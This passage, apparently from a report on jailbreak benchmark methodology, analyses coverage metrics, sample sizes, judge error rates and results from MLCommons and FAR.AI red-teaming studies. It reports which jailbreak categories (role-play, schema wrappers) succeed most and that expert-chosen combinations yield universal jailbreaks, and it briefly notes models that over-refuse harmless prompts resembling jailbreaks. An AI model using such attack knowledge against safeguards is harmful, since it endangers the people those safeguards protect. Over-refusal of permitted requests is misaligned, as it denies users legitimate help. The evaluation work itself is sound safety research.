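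An auditor should count the attacks that contribute to the results, not every attack the team built. Maple and colleagues dropped one attack from their analysis, the only one for content framing and deception, so that category has no results.

| Level | Total | With all twelve attacks | With the eleven scored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| Categories | 8 | 8 (100%) | 7 (88%) |
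| Leaves | 17 | 8 to 12 (47% to 71%) | 7 to 11 (41% to 65%) |

The published results contain no evidence about attacks that surround a request with harmless-looking context. Checking only the families would miss this loss, because fragment assembly still represents the Composition and Ordering family.

### How evenly the tests are spread

A suite can cover every category and still consist almost entirely of one kind of attack. To measure balance, an auditor can calculate the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally filled categories that would be as varied as the actual mix. Ecologists use the same measure for the diversity of species. If $s_i$ is the share of tests in category $i$, then

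$$\text{effective number of categories} = \exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\right)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. It is zero when every test is in one category and highest when the tests are spread evenly. Empty categories add nothing to it.

The table shows two invented suites of twelve attacks each, with the same number of prompts per attack. The last column gives each category's attack success rate against an imaginary system.

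| Category | Concentrated suite | Even suite | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| Direct overrides | 3 | 1 | 20% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 2 | 2 | 30% |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| Content framing and deception | 0 | 2 | 30% |
| Fragment assembly | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Plain perturbations | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Transfer perturbations | 0 | 1 | 10% |
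| **Effective number of categories** | **3.3** | **7.6** | |

In the concentrated suite, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. Their entropy is 1.20, and exp(1.20) is about 3.3, so the suite covers four categories but is only as varied as one with 3.3 equal categories. The even suite has an entropy of 2.02, which is equivalent to about 7.6 equal categories. This number can't reach 8 because twelve attacks don't divide equally among eight categories.

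The same formula gives a range for the balance of version 1.0, even though its attacks are secret. Twelve attacks that fill eight categories have an effective number between 6.1 and 7.6, with the lowest value when one category has five attacks. For the eleven scored attacks in seven categories, the range is 5.3 to 6.6. These figures assume that each attack contributes about the same number of prompts, as Maple and colleagues imply when they estimate that one attack supplied roughly an eleventh of a system's results.

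Full coverage guarantees much less balance in a larger suite. A suite of 100 attacks with 93 in one category and one in each of the other seven has 100% coverage, but its effective number of categories is 1.5.

A builder who wants to estimate how a product will fare in actual use should match the mix of attacks that users send, if reliable data exist, instead of aiming for an even spread. The prevalence figures in the MLCommons taxonomy would be a poor substitute for such data, because using them as targets would skew the selection towards well-known attacks again.

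### Averaging over prompts or over categories

The most common overall score is an average over all attacked prompts, so categories with more prompts have more influence. The alternative is to calculate a rate for each category and then average those rates.

| Way of averaging | Concentrated suite | Even suite |
|---|---|---|
| Over prompts | 35.8% | 25.0% |
| Over the categories tested | 27.5% | 22.5% |

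The same system's results on the two suites differ by about 11 percentage points when averaged over prompts. Half of the concentrated suite is role-play, the system's greatest weakness. Averaging over categories reduces the difference to 5 points but can't remove it, because the concentrated suite has no results for four categories in which the system does fairly well.

Averaging over categories makes the score depend on how the taxonomy divides attacks. Splitting role-play into two categories, for example, would make it count twice. The MLCommons tree has two categories in each of its four families, so each family makes up a quarter of the average when all eight categories contain attacks. If a benchmark has no content-framing attacks, Composition and Ordering has only one of the seven remaining categories, and its weight falls to 14%.

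Neither average is correct for all purposes. In their methodology paper, Maple and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each kind of attack, which lets readers apply their own weights. This is the best solution if each category has enough prompts to give a meaningful rate.

### How many prompts a rate needs

A rate from a small sample can be far from the true rate by chance. For *n* independent prompts and a true unsafe rate of *p*, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

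$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With version 1.0's 24 seed prompts per hazard and a true unsafe rate of 15%, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 24), or about 7 percentage points. In repeated samples, about 95% of the measured rates would fall between about 1% and 29%. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take 142 prompts per hazard, and 2 points would take 319.

A perfect score on 24 prompts is weak evidence of safety, because a system that gives unsafe answers 5% of the time still has a 29% chance of getting one.

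Comparisons between systems are even less certain. If two systems each answer a separate set of 24 prompts and both have true rates near 15%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points. Sending both systems the same prompts usually reduces this error, because a hard prompt then affects both scores.

Applying more attacks to the same seeds adds less information than the number of answers suggests. If a builder applies eleven attacks to 24 seeds, the system gives 264 answers, but a request that it always refuses will produce eleven similar results. Statisticians adjust for this with

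$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of answers per seed and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same seed. With a correlation of 0.2, the 264 answers are worth 88 independent ones. The standard error at a true rate of 15% is then 3.8 points, not 2.2.

The judge's mistakes add uncertainty. The invented judge from the first section, which catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, would report a true rate of 15% as 39% on average. To recover the true rate, an analyst subtracts 0.3 from the reported rate and divides by 0.6, but the division also magnifies the chance error. With 24 prompts, the standard error rises from 7 percentage points to 17, even if the analyst knows the judge's error rates exactly.

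This helps to explain why MLCommons didn't publish each system's results by hazard. A member organisation had suggested releasing such sensitive figures only with margins of error, and Maple and colleagues adopted that condition. They could have calculated a margin for sampling alone, but it would have left out the judge's uncertainty, because the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict with no measure of confidence.

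Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0 as a design study, a first run that shows how much each part of the process adds to the variation in the results. Builders can then put their effort where it will help most. The 24-seed baseline is the smallest sample in the process, and they consider it the easiest to enlarge.

### How fast the grid grows

The MLCommons grid crosses hazards with attack types, and a builder who wants to publish a separate rate for each cell needs separate prompts for each one. The table shows how many attacked prompts one system would have to answer. With 142 independent prompts per cell, the standard error is 3 percentage points at a true rate of 15%.

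| Grid | Cells | With 24 prompts per cell | With 142 prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hazards × 8 attack categories | 88 | 2,112 | 12,496 |
| 11 hazards × 17 leaves | 187 | 4,488 | 26,554 |
| 11 hazards × 377 kinds of attack on safety training | 4,147 | 99,528 | 588,874 |

The last row uses the number of such categories in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy. No benchmark could test every category against every hazard precisely enough to be useful.

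A project the size of JailbreakRadar quickly reaches this limit. Testing each of its 17 attacks once with all 160 requests on all nine of its models requires 24,480 answers. That is still only ten answers per cell for each model, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points at a true rate of 15%. Repeating the tests under each of the paper's eight defences would require another 195,840.

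Builders should decide which rates they will publish before they divide up the prompts. Suppose a budget allows 264 attacked prompts, spread evenly over 11 hazards and 8 attack categories. Each combination of hazard and attack category gets three prompts, far too few to estimate a rate. Each attack category gets 33 prompts and each hazard gets 24, with standard errors of about 6 and 7 points. The builder can publish rough rates for each attack category and each hazard, and leave out rates for the individual combinations.

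### An audit of public benchmarks

Iyer and colleagues used their 24-cell grid of four targets and six techniques to check whether public benchmarks together cover the known attacks.

The targets come from STRIDE, which software engineers use to check for six kinds of security threat. Iyer and colleagues kept four: getting a model to produce harmful output, hijacking a system's tools, extracting private information and disrupting a service. They left out impersonation and the denial of past actions, which they judged irrelevant to attacks on a running model.

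They defined each technique by the defence that would stop it:

- **Instructional:** a model that always follows the right order of priority among its instructions.
- **Persuasion and deception:** safety training that withstands social manipulation.
- **Obfuscation:** a model that can decode any disguised text.
- **Cross-modal:** safety measures that work as well for images and sound as for text.
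- **Indirect injection:** a model that always distinguishes its users' instructions from outside data.
- **Model internals:** protections built into the model's architecture.

The main audit covered three benchmarks. HarmBench tests attacks on models. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test agents, which are AI systems that can use tools such as email. In both agent benchmarks, the attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads.

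Iyer and colleagues listed every attack method in HarmBench, matched each one to a leaf of their taxonomy and looked up that leaf's cell in the grid. They called a cell's coverage full if the benchmark had at least five methods in it or a set of tests dedicated to it, and partial if the benchmark had one to four methods in it. The agent benchmarks don't use individually named attacks, so the team placed these benchmarks directly in the grid by how their attacks reach the agent and what they aim to do.

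The table shows how many leaves each cell contains. Bold marks the cells that at least one of the three benchmarks covers.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78** (partial) | **108** | **125** | **53** (partial) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Extracting information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
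| Disrupting a service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench covers the four bold cells in the top row, and both agent benchmarks cover the two in the indirect injection column. Together they cover 6 of 24 cells, or 25%. Without the two partial cells, coverage falls to 4 of 24, or 17%.

Iyer and colleagues then added AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. None of these covered a new cell, because all three test for harmful output through obfuscation, and JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT also test for it through persuasion. None of the six benchmarks covers any cell in the service disruption row or the model internals column.

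### How well the audit holds up

Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells", but in their own table InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells. The appendices don't explain the discrepancy. The table does support the paper's narrower claim that HarmBench shares no cell with either agent benchmark. The paper's conclusion also contradicts itself by saying that the three benchmarks "converge on the same narrow slice" and that they have no overlap.

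The appendices explain the bold zero in the table, which looks like another mistake because it marks a covered cell for which the taxonomy has no attacks. The team placed the agent benchmarks by their methods and goals, without matching them to leaves, so a benchmark could land in a cell that has no leaves.

But another appendix describes the same cell as a gap in the literature, even though InjecAgent alone has 544 data-stealing cases there. Similar attacks in the papers may have been classified under tool hijacking, since an agent that leaks data often does so by using a tool. If Iyer and colleagues had required a matching leaf for every benchmark, coverage would have been 5 cells. If they had sorted the published attacks by goal, as they did the benchmarks, the cell would probably have contained some leaves and coverage would have stayed at 6.

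The partial coverage of instructional attacks is also doubtful. It rests on three HarmBench methods. One of them, Direct Request, is the harmful request with no attack applied, and the other two use a language model to rewrite the request. None of the three clearly tests whether a model prioritizes its instructions correctly.

The labels for depth are inconsistent too. JailbreakBench is labelled "full" for obfuscation based on one method, GCG, and "partial" for persuasion based on PAIR and some hand-written prompts. This doesn't change the number of covered cells, but it means "full" doesn't reliably show how thoroughly a benchmark tests a type of attack.

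None of these problems affects the most important finding, that the six benchmarks contain no tests of service disruption or model internals. As Iyer and colleagues point out, regrouping the techniques couldn't fill the service disruption row. The figure of 25% is much less robust, because it depends on what an auditor counts:

| What the auditor counts | Covered by the three benchmarks |
|---|---|
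| Cells | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Targets with at least one covered cell | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Techniques with at least one covered cell | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Leaves that lie in a covered cell | 409 of 507 (81%) |

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells rather than leaves because areas that researchers have neglected have few leaves as a result. This is a fair objection to counting leaves, but counting cells gives service disruption through obfuscation, which has one leaf, the same weight as harmful output through obfuscation, which has 125. Neither method measures how much harm an attack could do.

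The right denominator also depends on the benchmark's purpose. A test of single text messages that seek harmful output, with no access to the model's internals, belongs mainly in the instructional, persuasion and obfuscation cells. It could test those three thoroughly and still score only 3 out of 24. The low score would be a reason not to present the benchmark as a test of overall security, but it wouldn't mean the benchmark needs attacks outside its scope.

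Some gaps require new measurements as well as new attacks. In one study that Iyer and colleagues cite, an attack made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much text while their answers stayed correct. A judge that checks only for harmful content would miss this attack. To measure such attacks, a benchmark would need to record output length, delay and cost.

Iyer and colleagues show how a builder could fill such a gap, using the cell for service disruption through instructions as an example. They list its 13 leaves, collect published results for them and work out which measurements each attack requires. The procedure would work equally well for an empty category in a jailbreak benchmark, where the existing judge might be enough.

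The audit supports claims only about the six benchmarks it examined. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that private test suites may cover more, but the audit also omits many public ones. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks of how safely agents behave, while Iyer and colleagues audited two such benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues found broad coverage of risks but warned that counting covered categories often exaggerates how deeply benchmarks test them.

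Its team also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). Four benchmarks are a small sample, and because they covered three kinds of risk, the rankings could differ without any being wrong. If the result is typical, a good score in one category is little reason to expect a good score in an untested one.

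### When full coverage misleads

A suite can have full coverage under one taxonomy and gaps under another. None of the eight MLCommons categories is for persuasion, so a suite could fill them all and still miss persuasion, one of the seven families in the taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues. An auditor can look for such gaps by labelling the same attacks under a second taxonomy from a different team. The auditor should also recheck borderline attacks before declaring a category full or empty.

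Broad categories also hide gaps. Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing their catch-all leaf for altered images into four narrower ones, and note that splits like this wouldn't change the number of covered cells. Readers therefore can't tell from the cell count whether a benchmark tests one kind of altered image or all four.

Even HarmBench's 18 methods could cover at most 18 of the 364 leaves in its four cells, or 5%. Counting leaves would reveal more of these gaps, but coverage would still depend on how finely the taxonomy divides attacks. If MLCommons split one covered leaf into four and the suite had an attack in only one of them, its twelve attacks would cover at most 12 of 20 leaves (60%) instead of 12 of 17 (71%).

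A category can also contain an attack that hardly works. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* showed that the success of bijection learning depends heavily on its settings. A builder who chose the weakest settings would get the same credit for coverage as one who chose the strongest, even though the weakest settings would make the tested system look safe against the whole category.

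One safeguard is to count a category as covered only if its attack raises the unsafe rate on at least one reference model outside the benchmark. An attack that fails this check may still work on other models. But until the builder finds such a model, a low score in that category is weak evidence that a system can resist such attacks.

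## What a taxonomy-guided benchmark found

In October 2026, MLCommons published the results of version 1.0, its first jailbreak benchmark with attacks chosen using a taxonomy. Across eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain seed prompts to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. A year earlier, version 0.5 had reported a gap of 19.8 points. The two versions used different attacks and systems, which could account for the entire drop, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that systems have become safer.

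### The eight systems

Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, partly to keep their secret prompts away from companies that run closed models. They ranked models by one month's downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and took at most one per company in each of two size classes. "Accessible" models have up to 31 billion parameters, and "large" models have more. They selected five of each, but two accessible models became unavailable before testing finished, leaving three accessible models and five large ones.

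The accessible models had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so the large models must have averaged about −0.5, which means the attacks made almost no measured difference to them as a group. If the two classes had been weighted equally, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

Maple and colleagues call the difference between the classes preliminary because they tested so few systems. The attacks may also have suited small models, since the team chose attack settings on three models, two with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One of those two was also among the accessible systems tested. The difference also depends on where the classes are divided. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with a negative gap, counts as large, and moving it to the accessible class would lower that class's average to about 16 points at most.

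### Results by hazard

The table shows the unsafe-answer rates for all eight systems together.

| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Plain seed prompts | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
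| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| **Overall** | **7.57** | **11.08%** | **18.65%** |

Some of the baseline rates come from very few unsafe answers. With 24 seed prompts and eight systems, each hazard has 192 baseline answers, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers and the 20.31% for sexual content is 39. The standard error of the sexual content baseline alone is about 2.9 points, so the negative gap for that hazard could easily be due to chance.

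Baseline rates span almost 19 points across the eleven hazards, while rates under attack span only eight, so a hazard's gap depends mostly on its baseline. The correlation between baseline and gap is −0.91. Maple and colleagues explain that systems already refuse most plain requests about violent crime, so attacks have more refusals to overcome there.

Version 0.5 shows the same pattern, but the hazards are in a different order. Hate has the safest baseline and the largest gap, at 25.7 points, compared with 19.3 for violent crimes. In version 1.0, hate has one of the least safe baselines and a gap of only 4.1 points. A developer who used the gaps to set priorities would put hate ahead of violent crimes based on version 0.5 and far behind based on version 1.0.

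The violent-crime baseline is also surprisingly low given how the team chose the prompts. Every seed prompt had produced an unsafe verdict for at least two of the 12 screening systems, a rate of at least 17%, but the violent-crime prompts produced unsafe verdicts less than 2% of the time on the eight tested systems. The screening systems may have had weaker safeguards, or the judge may have wrongly flagged some of their answers.

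### Results by attack category

The differences between attack categories were much larger than those between hazards.

| Attack category | Average unsafe-answer rate |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| Direct overrides | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| Plain perturbations | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| Transfer perturbations | 12.0% to 14.9% |
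| Fragment assembly | Below 32.8% |
| Content framing and deception | No result |

Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they give the model a reason to comply or a rigid format to fill in than when they only change the surface of the request. However, the evidence for any one category may be limited. With eleven attacks in seven categories, at least three categories must contain only one attack.

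These rates can be used to estimate how the same systems would have scored on a different suite with the same judge. The table uses 13.5%, roughly the middle of the range, as the average for the four weaker categories.

| Attacks in the suite | Attack success rate | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The two strongest categories | 34% | 23 |
| Half from the two strongest, half from the four weaker ones | 24% | 13 |
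| The eleven attacks in version 1.0 | 18.65% | 7.57 |
| Only the four weaker categories | 12% to 15% | 1 to 4 |

A builder could therefore report a gap of 23 points or of almost nothing without changing the systems, the harmful requests or the judge.

Version 0.5 didn't allow this kind of estimate because Goel and colleagues numbered their attacks and withheld the names. Readers could learn that Tactic 1 had a large effect and Tactic 19 a negligible one, but not what either tactic did. With rates by category, a company that expects mostly role-play from its users can give the role-play rate more weight, and one whose product rejects rigidly formatted input can give less weight to wrappers and schemas.

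### Why the smaller gap doesn't show safer models

The mix of attacks alone could explain why the gap fell from 19.8 to 7.57 points. If about 84% of the attacked prompts in version 1.0 had come from the two strongest categories, the same eight systems would have had a gap of 19.8 points.

The mix of systems could also explain much of the smaller average gap in version 1.0. All 39 text systems in version 0.5 did worse under attack. In version 1.0, the three accessible models have an average gap close to that of version 0.5, and the large models lower the overall average.

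The two versions also used different seed prompts and judges. On the plain prompts, 20.1% of answers were unsafe in version 0.5 and 11.1% in version 1.0, so the results differed even without an attack. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as evidence of safer models. To find out whether models have improved, MLCommons could test some of the original 39 systems with version 1.0.

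### Three systems that scored better under attack

Three large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps. A fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. In version 0.5 too, for every individual attack except the most effective one, at least one system scored better with the attack than without it.

The low rate for encoding attacks may partly reflect systems' failure to understand the rewritten requests. Earlier research cited by Maple and colleagues describes a threshold of ability for attacks such as ciphers. A weaker model can't read the cipher and gives a harmless answer, while a stronger model reads it and may comply, unless its safety training covered requests in that form.

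Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the negative gaps. They occurred in three of the larger models, which should be better at reading disguised text, while the smaller models had the largest gaps. But a small model could fail to read the encoded requests and still have a large gap because it complies with role-play attacks.

Developers may also have trained a model to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, whatever the request. Such a model might answer a harmful request stated plainly but refuse the same request inside a familiar role-play. This training would protect users from known attacks, but the model might also refuse harmless prompts that look similar.

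A tester could check whether a system is reacting to the form of the prompt by applying the same attacks to harmless requests and seeing whether it refuses the rewritten versions but answers the plain ones. MLCommons is considering separate tests for refusals caused by the attack and those caused by the harm. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that already gives credit for answering harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score.

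The judge could have produced a negative gap by failing to decode harmful answers. Chance could also have contributed, since each system's baseline is based on 264 answers. At an unsafe rate of 11%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a gap slightly below zero might appear even if the attacks had no effect.

Maple and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. In any case, a negative gap on these eleven attacks is weak evidence of strong safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards failed 98% to 100% of the time in tests covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

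### An impossible error rate

The judge in version 1.0 is a group of language models that first checks whether the answer is a clear refusal, which always counts as safe. It then decodes any disguised text and scores the answer from 0 to 2 on "legitimization", which is how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and on "enablement", which is how much it helps someone carry it out. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe. For the other two hazards, privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts.

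The team measured the judge's errors against 859 human-labelled answers from 15 seed prompts, ten attacks and 12 systems. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, and one person labelled the rest. The nine agreed less on the two scores, legitimization (reliability 0.54) and enablement (0.63), than on the final verdict.

Compared with the human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues accepted more false alarms so that the judge would miss fewer unsafe answers.

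If those error rates applied to the whole benchmark, a true unsafe rate of *u* would give

$$\text{reported unsafe rate} = 0.836u + 0.379(1-u) = 0.379 + 0.457u$$

The true unsafe rate can't be below zero, so the judge would have to flag at least 37.9% of all answers. It flagged 18.65% under attack and 11.08% at baseline. Even the category with the highest rate, role-play and templates, reached only 35.7%. Solving the equation with the overall rate under attack gives a true unsafe rate of minus 42%.

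The judge's error rates must therefore have differed between the benchmark and the labelled answers. If it still caught 83.6% of unsafe answers on the benchmark, it wrongly flagged at most 18.65% of safe ones, less than half the rate measured on the labelled answers. The true unsafe rate under attack could then be anywhere from zero to about 22%.

A likely reason is that the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If the judge never flagged a refusal but wrongly flagged 37.9% of other safe answers, and refusals made up 80% of the safe answers in the benchmark, its overall false-alarm rate would be 7.6%. The true unsafe rate under attack would then be 14.6%, and the true gap would be about 10 points if the judge made the same errors on the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues don't report how many safe answers were refusals, so this explanation is a guess.

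Version 0.5 has a milder form of the same problem. Its judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe answers in a labelled set of 921 items, but rated only 20.1% of answers to plain prompts unsafe. Goel and colleagues had applied attacks to the labelled items, so a lower false-alarm rate on plain prompts isn't surprising.

MLCommons tries to limit the effect of such errors by dividing each system's unsafe rate by that of a reference system and grading the ratio. This cancels any error that multiplies both rates by the same factor. But false alarms add to both rates, and division doesn't remove them. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% for the reference system and 20% for the system being graded. The graded system is four times as unsafe and should get a "Poor". With a judge that catches 83.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates would be 13.7% and 24.7%. The ratio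 falls to 1.8, and the system gets a "Fair".

### Six judges compared

Other judges make fewer errors, at least on other sets of answers. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The first has 400 answers, including refusals, from four models. The second has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them explicit refusals. People labelled 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks.

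A judge called JADES was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% on the first and 95.2% on the second. It divides the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. StrongREJECT's judge came second. It checks for a refusal and then grades how specific and convincing the response is. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

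The counts below, calculated from Mu's percentages, show the errors of these three judges on the second set.

| Judge | Safe answers flagged, out of 257 | Successful jailbreaks missed, out of 73 | Attack success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |
| Human labels | – | – | 22.1% |

JailbreakBench's judge was wrong about 48 answers, three times as many as JADES, yet its overall rate was only 2.5 points higher because false alarms offset most of its missed jailbreaks. A benchmark can therefore report a roughly correct overall rate even when its judge makes many mistakes. If the missed jailbreaks come mainly from one kind of attack and the false alarms from another, the rates for both kinds will be wrong.

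Mu aimed to test whether the judges behave consistently across families of attack, but reports results only for each set as a whole, so readers can't tell whether JADES, for example, is as reliable on encoded answers as on role-play. The study is also limited because both sets are in English and the team that designed JADES built the first one. Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying language model, which allows a fair comparison of their procedures, but the judges may perform differently in their original form.

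The error rates of these judges can't be compared directly with the MLCommons figures, because the answers and the definitions of success differ. But the two best methods both divide the judgment into parts, which suggests that doing so helps. The MLCommons judge also does this and still produced many false alarms, so dividing the judgment isn't enough by itself.

### What judge errors do to category comparisons

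An uneven judge could create most of the difference between role-play and encoding. Imagine that both kinds of attack get unsafe answers 10% of the time and that the judge catches 83.6% of them in each case. It wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to encoded prompts but 30% of safe answers to role-play, perhaps because it mistakes dark fiction for real help. The benchmark would then report

$$0.836 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 90\% = 12.9\%$$

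for encoding and

$$0.836 \times 10\% + 0.30 \times 90\% = 35.4\%$$

for role-play. These are close to the published results, although the two attacks work equally well in this example.

The difference is probably not just a judging error, since Maple and colleagues note that earlier studies also found role-play effective. But its size is uncertain, and so is the order of the four weaker categories, which are within 3 points of each other. The estimates for alternative suites are also uncertain because they predict this judge's verdicts, not how often the systems would give harmful answers.

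In version 0.7, MLCommons warned that overall error rates can hide a judge's blind spots and advised checking each family of attacks separately, but the version 1.0 paper gives only overall rates. Other projects publish more detail. Timm and colleagues break down their judge's errors on 600 human-labeled answers by area of harm and by tested model. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports how many answers of each type its judges label as jailbreaks.

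MLCommons may already have enough labels for a rough breakdown. It has 859 answers, an average of 86 for each of the ten attacks. With 64 independent safe answers in a category, the standard error of a 20% false-alarm rate is 5 points, which is small enough to detect the difference in the example above. The real uncertainty would be greater because the answers come from only 15 seed prompts. The team would also need new labels for two attacks that it added after collecting the answers.

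Maple and colleagues don't describe the problem with the judge that also left content framing and deception without a result. Reporting a rate from a judge known to be unsuitable could have misled readers more than omitting it. But the missing attack could have changed the overall score considerably. If it had contributed as many answers as each of the others, the attack success rate would have been 17.1% had it always failed and 25.4% had it always succeeded, with a gap of 6 to 14 points.

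## What each approach misses: strong attacks, new attacks and hidden test sets

A balanced suite gives weak attacks the same weight as strong ones, but somebody who wants a harmful answer will use whatever works. Suppose a suite has one attack in each of the eight MLCommons categories. Two of them succeed 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, the rates that Maple and colleagues report for role-play and for wrappers, and the other six succeed 13% of the time each. The average is 18%. An attacker who knows which attack is strongest succeeds 36% of the time, and one who tries all eight on each request needs only one of them to work. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is

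$$1-(0.643\times 0.672\times 0.87^6)\approx 81\%$$

The real chance would probably be lower, because a system that refuses a request in one form will often refuse it in others too. At the extreme, the seven other attacks might work only on requests where the strongest one also works, and trying all eight would then succeed no more than 36% of the time. A builder who runs every attack on every request can measure the figure by counting the requests with at least one unsafe answer. The plain requests should get eight tries each as well.

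### Averages for comparison, maximums for security

Two systems can have the same average and very different weaknesses, as in this invented example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack | 10% | 80% |
| Each of the other seven attacks | 10% | 0% |
| **Average over eight attacks** | **10%** | **10%** |
| At least one of the eight works | 57%, if independent | 80% |

A company that claims its product resists jailbreaks should report how the product performs against the strongest attack, because one reliable attack is enough to refute the claim. System B fails badly against its strongest attack, although a single repair might fix the problem.

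The average is better than the maximum for comparing systems and finding what to repair. The maximum depends on one attack, so it can jump whenever a builder adds another. It also hides progress, because it would not change if a developer halved the success of the seven weaker attacks. Reporting a rate for each category gives readers both kinds of information.

A gathered suite finds the worst case only if somebody included the strongest attack. But a taxonomy with one place per category can exclude a strong attack because a similar one already fills the place. In the example with eight attacks, if the outcomes were independent, adding a second role-play attack with a 35.7% success rate would raise the chance of at least one success from 81% to 88%, while adding another weak attack from a different category would raise it to 84%. However, the two role-play attacks would probably work on many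 of the same requests, so the weak attack might add just as much.

Neither kind of fixed suite can include attacks that adapt to a system's answers, so even the result of its most successful attack is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Random choice against expert choice

A July 2026 experiment by FAR.AI gives some idea of how much a benchmark misses if its builders don't look for strong attacks. Timm and colleagues made two pools of attacks from the same 67 building blocks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer, a specialist who tests systems by attacking them, chose another 500. The team spread both pools about evenly over 23 core strategies, the building blocks that carry the harmful request.

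The test set had 360 requests, 72 in each of five areas of harm. Running both pools on every request would have taken more than two million answers across four models, so the team first tried each combination on eight requests per area and kept it for an area only if at least half succeeded. Combinations that passed went on to 24 new requests and then to all 72. A combination with a true success rate of 75% has less than a 3% chance of failing the first screen, so the method saves much testing and loses few strong attacks.

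The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Having an expert choose the attacks raised the share of universal jailbreaks about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. The expert used a small group of effective building blocks, while the random pool included many that made no difference or reduced an attack's success. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more areas of harm.

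The models rank in the same order in both pools, but the gap between them differs. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random pool and 1.7 times as many in the expert pool. A buyer could have used either pool to find out which model was more vulnerable, but the random pool's figure of 1.8% would have been badly misleading about how easily a skilled attacker could break Gemini.

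Timm and colleagues also paired two vulnerable models with five areas of harm, which made ten pairs, such as Grok with chemical weapons. They ranked the pairs by the average success rate of the random attacks, and again by that of the expert attacks. The correlation between the rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. They conclude that the expert attacks were stronger at the same weak points and didn't expose different ones.

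That conclusion goes a little too far. The correlation shows that both pools did best against the same models and areas of harm, but two attacks can succeed in the same area for different reasons. The expert also had to use the same building blocks as the program, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a weakness that none of the 67 building blocks exploits. The result is also based on only ten pairs and one expert.

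### What the counts leave out

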